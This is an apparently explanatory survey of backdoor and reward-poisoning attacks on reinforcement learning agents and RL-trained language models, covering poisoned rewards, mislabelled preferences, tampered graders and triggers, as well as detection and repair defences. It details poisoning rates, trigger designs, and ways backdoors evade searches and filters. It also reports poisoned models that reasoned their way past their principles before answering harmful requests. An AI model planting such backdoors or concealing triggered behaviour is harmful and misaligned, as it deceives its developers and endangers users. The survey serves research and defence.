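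BadRL's results also seem to contradict the idea that harmful actions are hard to teach. BadRL poisons the states where obeying the trigger loses the most reward, with a bonus no larger than the game's smallest positive reward, and still reaches 100% obedience, probably because its trigger is tuned. Without that tuning, it had a lower success rate than *TrojDRL* in all six tasks of the SleeperNets comparison. Rathbun and colleagues later suggested that BadRL chooses the most important states, "and thus hardest to poison", although in Highway Merge the problem was that it found too few states to poison.

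### Learning to lose

In *BACKDOORL*, where the victim imitates both a winning policy and a losing one, the attacker trains the loser by maximising

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\big(c - R_1(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $R_1$ is the agent's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant that penalises every extra step. The victim never receives this false reward itself, so the attacker doesn't have to outbid anything.

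Training an agent to lose works better than having it stand still, because a motionless robot can get in its opponent's way. In a race between two-legged robots, the trained loser lost after 54 steps on average, and a motionless robot after 110. In a race between four-legged "ants", the figures were 223 and 266.

The trigger is the opponent standing still for a moment. The table shows how the victim's results changed.

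| Game | Won, no trigger | Won, trigger | Tied, no trigger | Tied, trigger | Lost, no trigger | Lost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 69.3% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2% | 54.7% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

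The trigger made the victim win less often in all four games, by 17 to 37 percentage points. The paper also says that the victim lost more often, but this is not true of the humanoid race, where it lost much less often because most games became ties. Since the attacker is the opponent, using the trigger in that race cut the attacker's own chance of winning from 52% to 21%. This counts as a successful attack only if the attacker wanted to stop the victim from winning rather than to win. In Sumo, the attacker's chance of winning rose by less than 5 percentage points.

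The baseline figures come from two normal agents playing each other with no trigger, so they don't show how a normal agent does against an opponent that stands still. Such an opponent should usually be easier to beat, so in the races the missing control probably doesn't make the attack look more effective than it is. The effect in sumo is less clear, because a motionless opponent may make ties more likely whichever agent it faces.

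The agents in *BACKDOORL* compete. *BehaviorGuard* notes that the harm can spread further in cooperative games, because one agent's misbehaviour can disrupt the whole team.

### How much damage does the trigger do by itself?

In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies a finished policy and later disturbs the environment it runs in. No one alters a reward or trains the victim on poisoned data. The study helps answer this question because it comes close to separating the damage done by the policy from that done by the disturbance.

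A robot crosses a six-by-six grid to reach a flag worth 20 points, avoiding traps that subtract 10 points. Another flag is worth 2 points. The robot normally moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each. The attacker, who sees the robot's position 80% of the time, can set the chance of slipping to each side to 0% or 30%. The attacker designs the policy and the timing of the disturbances together, but the policy must achieve at least 80% of the best possible value when nobody interferes.

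Interference reduced the backdoored policy's value by 91%, from 13.49 to 1.27. When Wei and colleagues required the policy to be fully optimal, which leaves the attacker almost no room to build in a weakness, interference still reduced its value to 7.67. The optimal value without interference is between 13.49 and about 16.9 (13.49 divided by 0.8), so interference alone reduced a good policy's value by 43% to 55%. Much of the 91% fall would therefore have happened without a backdoor.

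The disturbance also breaks the paper's stealth rule, which limits the change in any transition probability to 0.2. The higher slip rate lowers the chance of moving in the intended direction from 0.8 to 0.4.

In another run, the attacker had separate aims, earning points when the robot reached the less valuable flag or a trap. The robot's value fell further, to −1.40, even though the attacker was no longer trying only to minimise it. An attacker trying only to minimise that value could have used the same strategy, so 1.27 was not the worst achievable result. Wei and colleagues say their algorithm finds only a local optimum.

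An ordinary trigger usually had little effect on clean agents in the experiments that tested this. *PNAct* tested twelve combinations of robot task and training algorithm, and measured the safety cost as well as the return. The average cost fell in seven cases and rose in five, by at most 3.2 points (from 28.2 to 31.4). The return of an unpoisoned agent controlling a simulated ant rose from 54 to 89 when the trigger appeared, but the standard deviation was more than 30 both times. In a poisoned agent, noise of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the backdoor.

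### A physical robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* presents DGBA, an attack that uses a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. The TurtleBot3 robot steers by camera and by lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The attacker can change what the camera sees but not the lidar readings, so the network receives the same patch with different lidar readings each time. The attacker therefore uses an image generator to produce many versions of the patch during training.

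Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker can't change the reward. Instead, the training procedure takes the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, adds the patch to their images, and directly adjusts the network towards the target movement. The possible targets are turning left, turning right, driving straight and stopping. An attacker would need control of the training code to do this, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of an attacker who can only alter a small share of the training data.

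Choosing steps at random instead of by importance lowered the attack success rate from 83.5% to 51.6%. This suggests that the difficulty of poisoning decisive moments comes from having to make obedience worthwhile with a fixed reward, since DGBA uses no reward. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also selects the most influential steps, and adapts its false rewards to the agent's value estimates.

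Without the patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean one. With the patch, the backdoored robot performed the target movement in 83.5% of trials. Older attacks did much worse on the same robot, with success rates of 57.0% for BadRL, 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets, which had reached 100% in simulation.

None of these figures measures how often the patch stopped the robot from reaching its goal. Photographs show it driving forward into an obstacle, so the backdoor can cause a collision. But the attack would also count as a success if the robot turned left at the patch and then found its way to the goal. In physical tests of Daze, the robots plainly failed, but Rathbun and colleagues give no failure rate.

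### The evidence side by side

The next table lists the measured cases. The last column matters because a trigger that confuses any agent would lower the score even without a backdoor.

| Attack and task | Behaviour taught | Measure | Trigger absent | Trigger present | Clean agent shown the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Hopper | Fall over | Return | 3,410 | 610 | Yes, 3,449 |
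| Zhang and colleagues, Walker2D | Fall over | Return | 3,378 | 962 | Yes, 3,350 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CartPole, largest margin | Push the cart right | Return | 468 | 136 | Yes, 464 |
| Cui and colleagues, BadRL in Breakout | One move at critical moments | Share of normal return | 100% | 15% | No |
| Cui and colleagues, TrojDRL in Q*bert | One move | Share of normal return | 78% | 95% | No |
| *BACKDOORL*, ant race | Lose quickly | Games won | 49.9% | 23.8% | No |
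| *BACKDOORL*, humanoid race | Lose quickly | Games won | 47.1% | 9.9% (mostly ties) | No |
| Wei and colleagues, grid | Do badly when the robot slips more | Discounted return | 13.49 | 1.27 | Nearly: an optimal policy scored 7.67 |
| *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, TurtleBot3 | Turn, drive on or stop | Goal reached | 89.1% | Not reported (83.5% obeyed) | No |
| *BAFFLE*, average of four offline tasks | Low-return actions | Return lost | 3.4% | 27.4%, trigger every 20 steps | Yes, 3.3% lost |

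Only the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' rows combined all three features: they changed rewards without tampering with actions, measured harm directly, and tested a clean agent with the trigger. They covered three simulated tasks, with five repetitions each. *BAFFLE* used the same control, but its attack also rewrote the recorded actions.

Attacks that change the agent's goal, such as those in Boxing and LavaWorld, give further evidence that the trigger can make the agent fail at its task. The attacker rewarded the failure itself, so obeying the trigger was nearly the same as failing.

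### How long the trigger must last, and whether agents recover

By the lemma, an agent without memory acts normally once the trigger disappears, starting from wherever it has ended up, and no losses arise beyond those already counted. Whether it recovers depends on the task. The bitcoin-trading agent can recover, but a Hopper that has fallen over can't, because the episode ends.

This is why a single trigger can make the agent fail in one task but not in another, and probably why *BAFFLE*'s trigger did more damage over 20 consecutive steps than over 20 scattered ones. BadRL can rely on isolated triggers because it saves them for moments from which the agent can't recover. According to Cui and colleagues, *TrojDRL* instead keeps attacking until the agent fails completely.

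Some target behaviours keep the trigger active. When the CartPole agent performs its target behaviour, the cart stays where the trigger applies. Something similar could happen with the TurtleBot3 if the target behaviour is to stop, because the robot stays where it can see the patch and may never move again. If the target behaviour is to turn left, the turn takes the patch out of the camera's view, and the robot may then continue to its goal. The published success rate combines the different behaviours, so it can't confirm this, but reporting how often the robot reached its goal would be an easy way to check.

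Agents with memory can keep misbehaving after the trigger has gone. *BACKDOORL* uses an LSTM in its victims for this reason, and trains the agent to lose quickly because the LSTM's memory fades. The attack still worked better when the opponent stood still for longer. The table shows how often the victim won.

| Length of trigger | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
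|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 steps | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| 30 steps | 16.5% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 50 steps | 17.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 100 steps | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% |

A five-step trigger caused most of the drop in the victim's win rate in the humanoid race, but in the ant race the victim still won 41% of its games, compared with about 50% without the trigger. The trained loser needs more than 200 steps to lose the ant race, so a victim that forgets the trigger has plenty of time to start winning again. In the humanoid games, the trained loser lost in 40 to 63 steps on average. A 100-step trigger would outlast a typical defeat there, so those results are weak evidence of whether the victim remembers the trigger after it ends.

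The effect lasted longer in Yang and colleagues' grid-crossing agent, which went to the attacker's corner even though it saw the trigger for only a single step. The agent had learned a new destination that it could reach with the skills it already had. An attacker who wants long-lasting misbehaviour from a brief trigger may therefore do better to teach a new goal than a single bad move.

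## Does the same thing happen in language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Several teams have trained language models that normally refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger appears. The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as the action. The reward usually comes from a separate program that scores the response, so the attacker often tampers with that program or its data instead of overwriting rewards one by one.

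### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses. The developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices and uses its scores as the rewards. Dishonest raters can corrupt the reward model by submitting false choices.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule checks the response, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. An attacker could change the rule or the stored solutions, or change only the tasks.

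The developer can also have another language model grade the responses. An attacker could then rewrite the grader's instructions or tamper with the grader itself.

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

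Suppose the model writes eight responses to a harmful request with the trigger present. One complies and earns a reward of 1, and the other seven refuse and earn 0. The advantage is 2.65 for complying and −0.38 for refusing. A reward of 100 would give the same advantages, because the formula divides out the scale. If training ends the episode after one response, complying also gives up no later reward. The size of the bonus therefore matters much less here than in games and robotics.

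The harder problem is getting the model to produce the behaviour. If all eight responses in a group are refusals, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that complies 8% of the time will do so at least once in about half of its groups of eight, compared with fewer than 1% of groups for a model that complies 0.1% of the time.

### Raters who mislabel examples

A false preference has to pass through two stages of learning before it changes behaviour. In the first, the reward model $r$ learns from the raters' choices. It estimates the probability that a rater prefers response $y^{+}$ to response $y^{-}$ for prompt $x$ as

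$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. In the second stage, the language model learns from the reward model's scores. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that false preferences affect the final policy less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated raters who added a secret word to some prompts and marked the more harmful response as better. They altered a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and used it to train models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

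Mislabelling only 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) was enough to mislead the reward model. When the secret word was present, the share of pairs in which it scored the harmless response higher fell from about 75% to 44%. Without the word, its accuracy stayed the same. With 5% mislabelled, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell to 28% when the word was present. This was an almost complete reversal, since the model is normally right 73% of the time and would score 27% if it reversed every judgement.

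The language model needed more false labels. At both model sizes, the behaviour survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were falsely labelled. A rate of 3% was enough with twice as much reinforcement learning, although the effect was weaker. That rate was also enough when all the false labels concerned one harmful topic, but then the behaviour spread little to other topics.

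The models stayed harmless when the secret word was absent. Adding the word to an unpoisoned model's prompts had no effect, so the false labels must have caused the behaviour.

### Why the second stage resists

The raters can't choose what the language model writes during reinforcement learning, and they don't score it. The reward model can't reward a harmful response until the language model happens to produce one. If the language model produced a harmful response to one in every thousand triggered prompts, one pass through 2,100 such prompts would produce about two examples, and one pass through 212 would usually produce none. The attack also depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts during reinforcement learning, since the language model would otherwise never see the secret word at that stage. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also be robust to false labels because honest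 raters often disagree.

Trainers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

Suppose the starting model writes one harmful response for every thousand refusals, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model scores the harmful response 0.5 higher than the refusal, the best policy gives the harmful response 13% of the time. If the gap is 1, that rises to 96%. Errors in the reward model may therefore have little effect on the policy until they are large.

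The reward model's confidence in its mistakes may help explain the 5% threshold. The smaller reward model's accuracy under the trigger hardly changed between 4% and 5% false labels (30% and 28%), but Rando and Tramèr found that its mistakes generally became more confident as the share of false labels grew.

A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. If the second stage protects the model, DPO should be easier to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that poisoning DPO took 0.5% of the data when they chose the examples carefully, but 4 to 5% when they chose them at random. The 0.5% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the minimum of 4% they report for RLHF with PPO.

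*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. When 2% of the preferences were false, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave harmful answers to every test request that contained the trigger. With PPO, poisoning even 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect.

That result also raises a question about the threshold from 2023. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train the model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr used their altered data in this step too, for simplicity, but state that the attack works without altering the fine-tuning data. In the later tests, poisoning the reward model worked only when the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. The two studies used different models and data, which may explain the disagreement.

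Poisoning only the fine-tuning data also failed. It produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time at first, but clean reinforcement learning or clean DPO reduced this to almost zero. Based on the formula above, the combination probably works because the altered examples make the harmful response more likely in the starting model, so the false reward has something to amplify.

### When the checker is honest

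In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without changing the checker. They added 200 altered prompts, about 2% of the data, to training sets for maths, science and coding. In these examples, the model lost its reward if it refused a harmful request but could still receive it if it complied.

Whether this is reward poisoning depends on how strictly one uses the term. The attacker changes which behaviour earns the reward but does not alter any reward values. The checker applies its rule correctly every time, so an owner who audited only the checker would find nothing wrong. Strictly speaking, this is an attack on the training experience, like Daze and *Fox in the Henhouse*, though it teaches the model much the same thing as a false reward would.

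The table shows the results for models trained on maths. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original model | Harmful compliance, poisoned model with trigger | Maths accuracy after clean training | Maths accuracy after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
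| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |

The larger Qwen models were somewhat more resistant, but all five complied with most harmful requests under the trigger. The paper reports an average safety loss of 73%, but the published figures for its three kinds of task average 69% harmful compliance, a rise of 55 percentage points.

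Part of that rise comes from the trigger itself. The 13.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matches the unpoisoned model's average on three sets of harmful requests without the trigger. When Guo and colleagues added the trigger, that average rose to 23.5%. The poisoned model averaged 65.2% on the same three sets, so the trigger alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase and the training for the rest.

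The poisoning made the models less safe when the trigger was present but barely changed their maths accuracy. Without the trigger, the clean and poisoned models' safety scores were within 0.6 points of each other. As with the robots that broke a safety limit, the return can stay high while the model does something its developer forbids.

Guo and colleagues found that the number of altered examples mattered more than their share of the data, since the attack worked about equally well in larger training sets with the same number of altered examples. It also worked on a small model trained to reason at length before answering, raising harmful compliance from 22.5% to 84.2%. A practical weakness of the attack is that its trigger, a long set of instructions, is easier to notice than a single word.

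Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples. In the 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning produced more harmful compliance on familiar kinds of request (79% against 69%), but reinforcement learning produced more on unfamiliar tasks (82% against 39%), which involved harmful actions by software agents and risky code. Rando and Tramèr had likewise found that supervised fine-tuning alone didn't spread the behaviour to new topics. Of the three methods Guo and colleagues compared, RLHF was the hardest to poison.

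### A grader that rewards harm only under the trigger

The closest match to the classic attack on games is an experiment by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, using a model grader whose rewards depended on a trigger, which was a particular style of wording. The grader rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests when the trigger was present and penalised them when it was absent.

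After 60 training steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% for new triggered requests but barely changed for plain requests. The behaviour spread somewhat to one other style of rewriting but hardly at all to two others. The model lost little ability on tests of scientific knowledge and instruction following.

The 8% starting rate probably helped, because the model was already producing some harmful answers for the grader to reward. The trigger also appeared in half of each training batch, far more often than in the attacks on games. Khursheed and colleagues call the set-up very contrived and the attacker's control over the reward somewhat unrealistic. The experiment shows that a language model can learn the behaviour from conditional rewards, but not how few false rewards would be enough.

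They repeated the attack on models they had first trained to follow a written list of principles, including one against causing harm. These models learned the misbehaviour more slowly, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but had nearly caught up with the original model by step 120. Continuing to reward the principles on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%. A model trained on the same list without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule doesn't seem to have caused the slower learning.

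Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, so they hadn't simply forgotten their principles. The model without this earlier training did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Some effects also went beyond the trigger, as all the models took harmful actions more often in a separate test of agents in a simulated workplace.

### Graders with a hidden preference

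A grader can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. *Insider Training*, a 2025 LASR Labs study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, used graders to train a 12-billion-parameter model to write concisely. One grader also gave higher scores to text that praised a chosen subject, either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

The student's preference for the chosen subject rose from about 20% to over 40% in questions that offered an alternative. When asked to name its favourite animal or country, the student became more likely to name the turkey but not the United Kingdom. The preference did not depend on a trigger, so the study shows that a grader can steer a student but not that it can plant a hidden response to one. Draganov and colleagues leave the comparison with backdoors to future work.

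The attacker also replaced a quarter of the training prompts with ones likely to bring up the chosen subject. Without these prompts, the student would rarely have mentioned turkeys, and the grader would have had little to reward. The attack reduced the student's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by 10 to 15 percentage points, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subject from the students' text by having them write only made-up syllables or numbers. The grader was a model that preferred one animal, and the students' preferences shifted towards that animal in 17 of 48 settings. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores that differed between graders with different favourite animals, the shift disappeared in both settings they tested.

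These effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by around 7% and rarely changed the students' answers. The students had only one to two billion parameters, and Kim and Choi detected no shift when the grader was a larger model or came from a different model family.

Poisoned training data can also make a grader respond to a trigger. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of a grader's training data and tripled the scores it gave to an attacker's responses. They studied graders that evaluate finished models, not graders that supply training rewards. Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on rewards from a poisoned grader could also learn to respond to the trigger, if the trigger appeared in the model's training prompts.

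### Language models that act as agents

Developers increasingly train language models to use tools and complete tasks over many steps. Some companies offer this training as a service, and the customer supplies the tasks and the reward function. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer's harmful reward function can undo a model's safety training, raising the harm score of gpt-oss-20b on one standard test from 0.25 to 79.2 out of 100. The resulting model needs no trigger to behave harmfully, so this is reward poisoning without a backdoor.

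Researchers have mostly used other kinds of training data to plant backdoors in language-model agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an early attack called BadAgent used supervised fine-tuning to make agents download malicious software or buy a chosen product, with success rates above 85%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plants the backdoor earlier, in the pretraining text, and tests it after each later stage of training, including the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

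Attackers can also exploit reinforcement learning when the work is shared between computers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a version of GRPO in which participants exchange the responses they generate. Malicious participants shared poisoned responses to maths and coding tasks, and their attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time after as few as 50 rounds. As in adversarial inception, the model learns from actions it never took. This avoids the exploration problem, because the attacker supplies responses the model would be unlikely to try.

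No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on long agent tasks using both false rewards and a trigger. On such tasks, an agent that obeyed the trigger partway through could again lose later reward, unless the attacker changed the goal itself, as in the grid-world attacks.

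## Can a poisoned reward or a poisoned agent be found and repaired?

An owner can check the training process, examine the finished agent, or watch the agent while it works. Most published defences start from a finished agent, because their designers assume that someone else trained it and that the owner never saw the rewards.

### Keeping attackers away from training

In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues advised practitioners to isolate their training systems from outsiders. This would keep out an intruder who rewrites stored rewards, but it wouldn't protect against a dishonest training provider or a tampered library that the owner installs on the isolated machine.

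A malicious simulator would get through in the same way, and checking its physics isn't enough to find it. The 2026 attack by Rathbun and colleagues leaves the simulator's physics and lighting unchanged, so an unmodified simulator could have produced every movement. An owner who has a trusted copy of the simulator could replay the agent's chosen actions in it and look for steps that end differently. But the noise that unmodified simulators add would make some untampered steps differ too.

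Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might also be able to protect tasks by using the features that made Highway Merge hard to poison, such as ending the episode after a crash. But Q-Incept still succeeded 62% of the time there, so these features don't prevent the attack.

### What a recomputed reward would expose

An owner who knows the reward function $R$ can calculate the rewards again on a separate, trusted machine and flag every step where

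$$r_t \neq R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

This comparison would also catch a false reward of ordinary size, which a range check misses because it finds only impossible values. In the robot example, the stored reward for turning left at the yellow square is 1, but the recomputed reward is 0.

The owner could recheck a random sample of steps instead of every step. If the attacker alters a share $\beta$ of the rewards, a sample of $n$ steps contains at least one false reward with probability $1-(1-\beta)^n$. At the 0.025% rate used in *TrojDRL*, rechecking about 12,000 of the 80 million steps would give a 95% chance of finding one. At the 0.001% rate that SleeperNets needed in Breakout, the owner would have to recheck about 300,000 steps for the same chance.

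The table shows the expected results of the comparison. They are inferred from how the attacks work, because nobody seems to have tested this defence against them.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Would a recomputed reward differ? |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, SleeperNets, UNIDOOR | Rewards in triggered states | Yes |
| Q-Incept | Recorded actions and rewards | Yes, but correcting the rewards leaves the false actions |
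| BAFFLE | Actions and rewards in a stored dataset | Usually, if the owner knows the reward function |
| Daze, *Fox in the Henhouse* | What happens after the agent acts | No |
| *Execute Order 66* | Training images | No |
| Altered prompts with an honest checker | Which tasks the language model sees | No |
| Dishonest raters | Preference labels | There is no formula to recompute, so other raters would have to judge again |
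| InfrectroRL | The finished network | No |

The states and actions used in the calculation must come from a log that the attacker can't access. Otherwise, the attacker could alter the log to match the false rewards.

An owner who finds a mismatch should also be wary of only restoring the true reward, because under Q-Incept the record would still pair the target action with the results of a better one. Discarding the run and looking for the intruder would be safer.

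### Methods borrowed from image classifiers

The first attempts to find backdoors in trained agents used methods designed for image classifiers. *TrojDRL* tested *activation clustering*, which groups training examples by the activity they produce in the network's last layer. In a poisoned image classifier, pictures of real stop signs and pictures with a trigger can get the same label for different reasons, so they form separate groups.

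The method failed on the Atari agents. Too few of the training states contained the trigger for those states to form their own group. The agent also seemed to have two different reasons for choosing the target action in ordinary play, so finding two groups was not evidence of tampering. Even when 10% of the examples contained the trigger, those examples fell inside one of the normal groups. The experimenters found a setting that separated the poisoned examples, but only because they already knew which ones were poisoned.

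A related method removes training examples that produce unusual activity in the network, then retrains it. The owner of an image classifier can retrain on the remaining labelled pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent has no list of correct actions to retrain on, and sending it back to the environment could expose it to the poison again.

*Neural Cleanse* needs no training data. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the network choose that output almost regardless of what else the input shows. If one output needs an unusually small change, that change may be the trigger. In Breakout, it produced a picture in which an owner could arguably recognise the targeted attack's trigger. It missed the untargeted attack, where the trigger leads to many different actions and no single output stands out.

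Finding a trigger is also easier than repairing the agent. In two sets of tests from 2026, agents repaired with Neural Cleanse scored even lower in Breakout with the trigger present than undefended agents did, and they also lost much of their normal score.

### Searching for behaviour that makes the agent fail

In a two-player game, the trigger can be a series of movements by the opponent, so there is no patch to reconstruct. Guo, Li and colleagues (*PolicyCleanse*, 2022) searched for such triggers by training a new opponent that earns reward whenever the suspected agent loses reward. They kept the suspected agent fixed and didn't need to see its parameters.

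The new opponent acts for $N$ steps, 40 in the ant race and 10 in the humanoid games, and then stands still for $M = 50$ steps. During the wait, the program adds up the suspected agent's rewards $R_T$ and reverses the sign:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M} R_T(t).$$

In the ant race, the opponent receives a large reward when the total is unusually high and a large penalty otherwise. In the humanoid games, its reward depends on whether the suspected agent falls over. This teaches the opponent to perform movements that work like the trigger, even if they don't match it exactly.

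The wait is necessary because a backdoored agent takes time to collapse after the trigger. Its rewards look much like a healthy agent's for the first few steps, and the difference becomes clear only after about 40 steps. Detection on a humanoid agent was most accurate with a wait of 50 steps.

Guo and colleagues ran many searches from different starting conditions and correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents they tested in each game. A single search was much less reliable, with success rates as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. If searches succeed independently, an owner would need about 25 of them at the 11.6% rate for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. A successful search usually took two to three hours on a 2018 graphics card.

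The method repairs an agent by working out better actions for episodes in which it failed, then training it to imitate those actions along with its normal play. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired with the fine-tuning method from *BACKDOORL*.

An attacker who knows about the search can avoid it by planting a behaviour that fails more slowly. Guo and colleagues built such agents for four games, and their own method missed all of them. The agents took 14 to 59% longer to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three of the games, the trigger hardly increased how often the agent lost. To evade the search, the attacker therefore had to give up most of the damage, at least for this kind of backdoor.

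That trade-off depends on measuring damage by lost return. If a backdoor breaks a safety limit without changing the return, the search has no signal to guide it. The same is true if the target action is harmless in the test environment but dangerous elsewhere.

### A faster search that also protects the agent

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, the kind of planning that Go programs use. The search tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and spends more attempts extending those that have already lowered the agent's reward.

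The table shows how often a search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the simulated mobile network, the agent assigns phones to base stations, and a malicious phone sends the trigger.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant race | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
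| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Plan2Cleanse's tree search was much better than PolicyCleanse at finding backdoors that respond unreliably, and it reported no triggers in unpoisoned agents. In the humanoid race, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse did little better than random movements, but it had less time than in its original humanoid tests, where it found about 80% of triggers in 3,000 episodes.

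Once the search has found a trigger, the program can protect the agent without retraining it. When an opponent makes a move similar to the trigger, the program simulates several responses and picks the one with the highest predicted return. In the humanoid race, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. An unpoisoned agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning ahead, which might help any agent. Giving the same planner to an unpoisoned agent would show how much. In the ant race, the protected agent won 31.3% of its games, compared with 40.3% for an agent repaired by PolicyCleanse.

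Each protected decision takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the races but only about 50 in the mobile network. The response in the mobile network took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for that task. The protected network carried more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the 12.1 carried by an unpoisoned one.

For Atari games, the program covers one part of the screen at a time and checks whether the agent changes its action. Between 70% and 94% of the useful frames pointed to the trigger's location. But Chen and colleagues tested this on a set of frames in which about 10% already contained the trigger. An owner who has never seen the trigger on screen has no such frames, so this version only locates a trigger that is already in use.

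The race and network agents carried BACKDOORL-type backdoors, and the Atari agents carried SleeperNets backdoors. The tests didn't include Q-Incept or Daze. Searching the finished agent's behaviour might work on those too, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, but only if the agent loses reward when it obeys the trigger. Chen and colleagues note that an owner can search for other outcomes, such as safety violations, although the owner then has to guess what kind of harm to look for. They also acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers.

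### Removing the trigger from what the agent sees

*State sanitisation*, which Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, filters the agent's observations while the agent is running. The owner first collects observations that contain no trigger and uses singular value decomposition to find the main patterns of variation in them. The filter then keeps only the part of each new observation that fits those patterns.

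Let $P$ be the filter, and suppose the trigger adds a fixed pattern $\tau$ to a state $s$. The agent then sees

$$P(s + \tau) = Ps + P\tau .$$

If the trigger shares nothing with the normal patterns, $P\tau$ is zero and the trigger disappears. $Ps$ must also stay close to $s$, or the agent loses information it needs to play. Under its assumptions, the theory guarantees that some filter setting gives both a low attack success rate and a high return. The defence therefore needs clean observations and a trigger that looks unlike them. An in-distribution trigger, such as two cars passing at once, doesn't meet the second requirement.

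Rathbun and colleagues tested the filter on Q-Incept in the game Q*bert. Against an ordinary trigger, the best setting cut the attack success rate to 18% and kept the return high. No setting worked against a trigger designed with the filter in mind, because any filter strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the agent's play.

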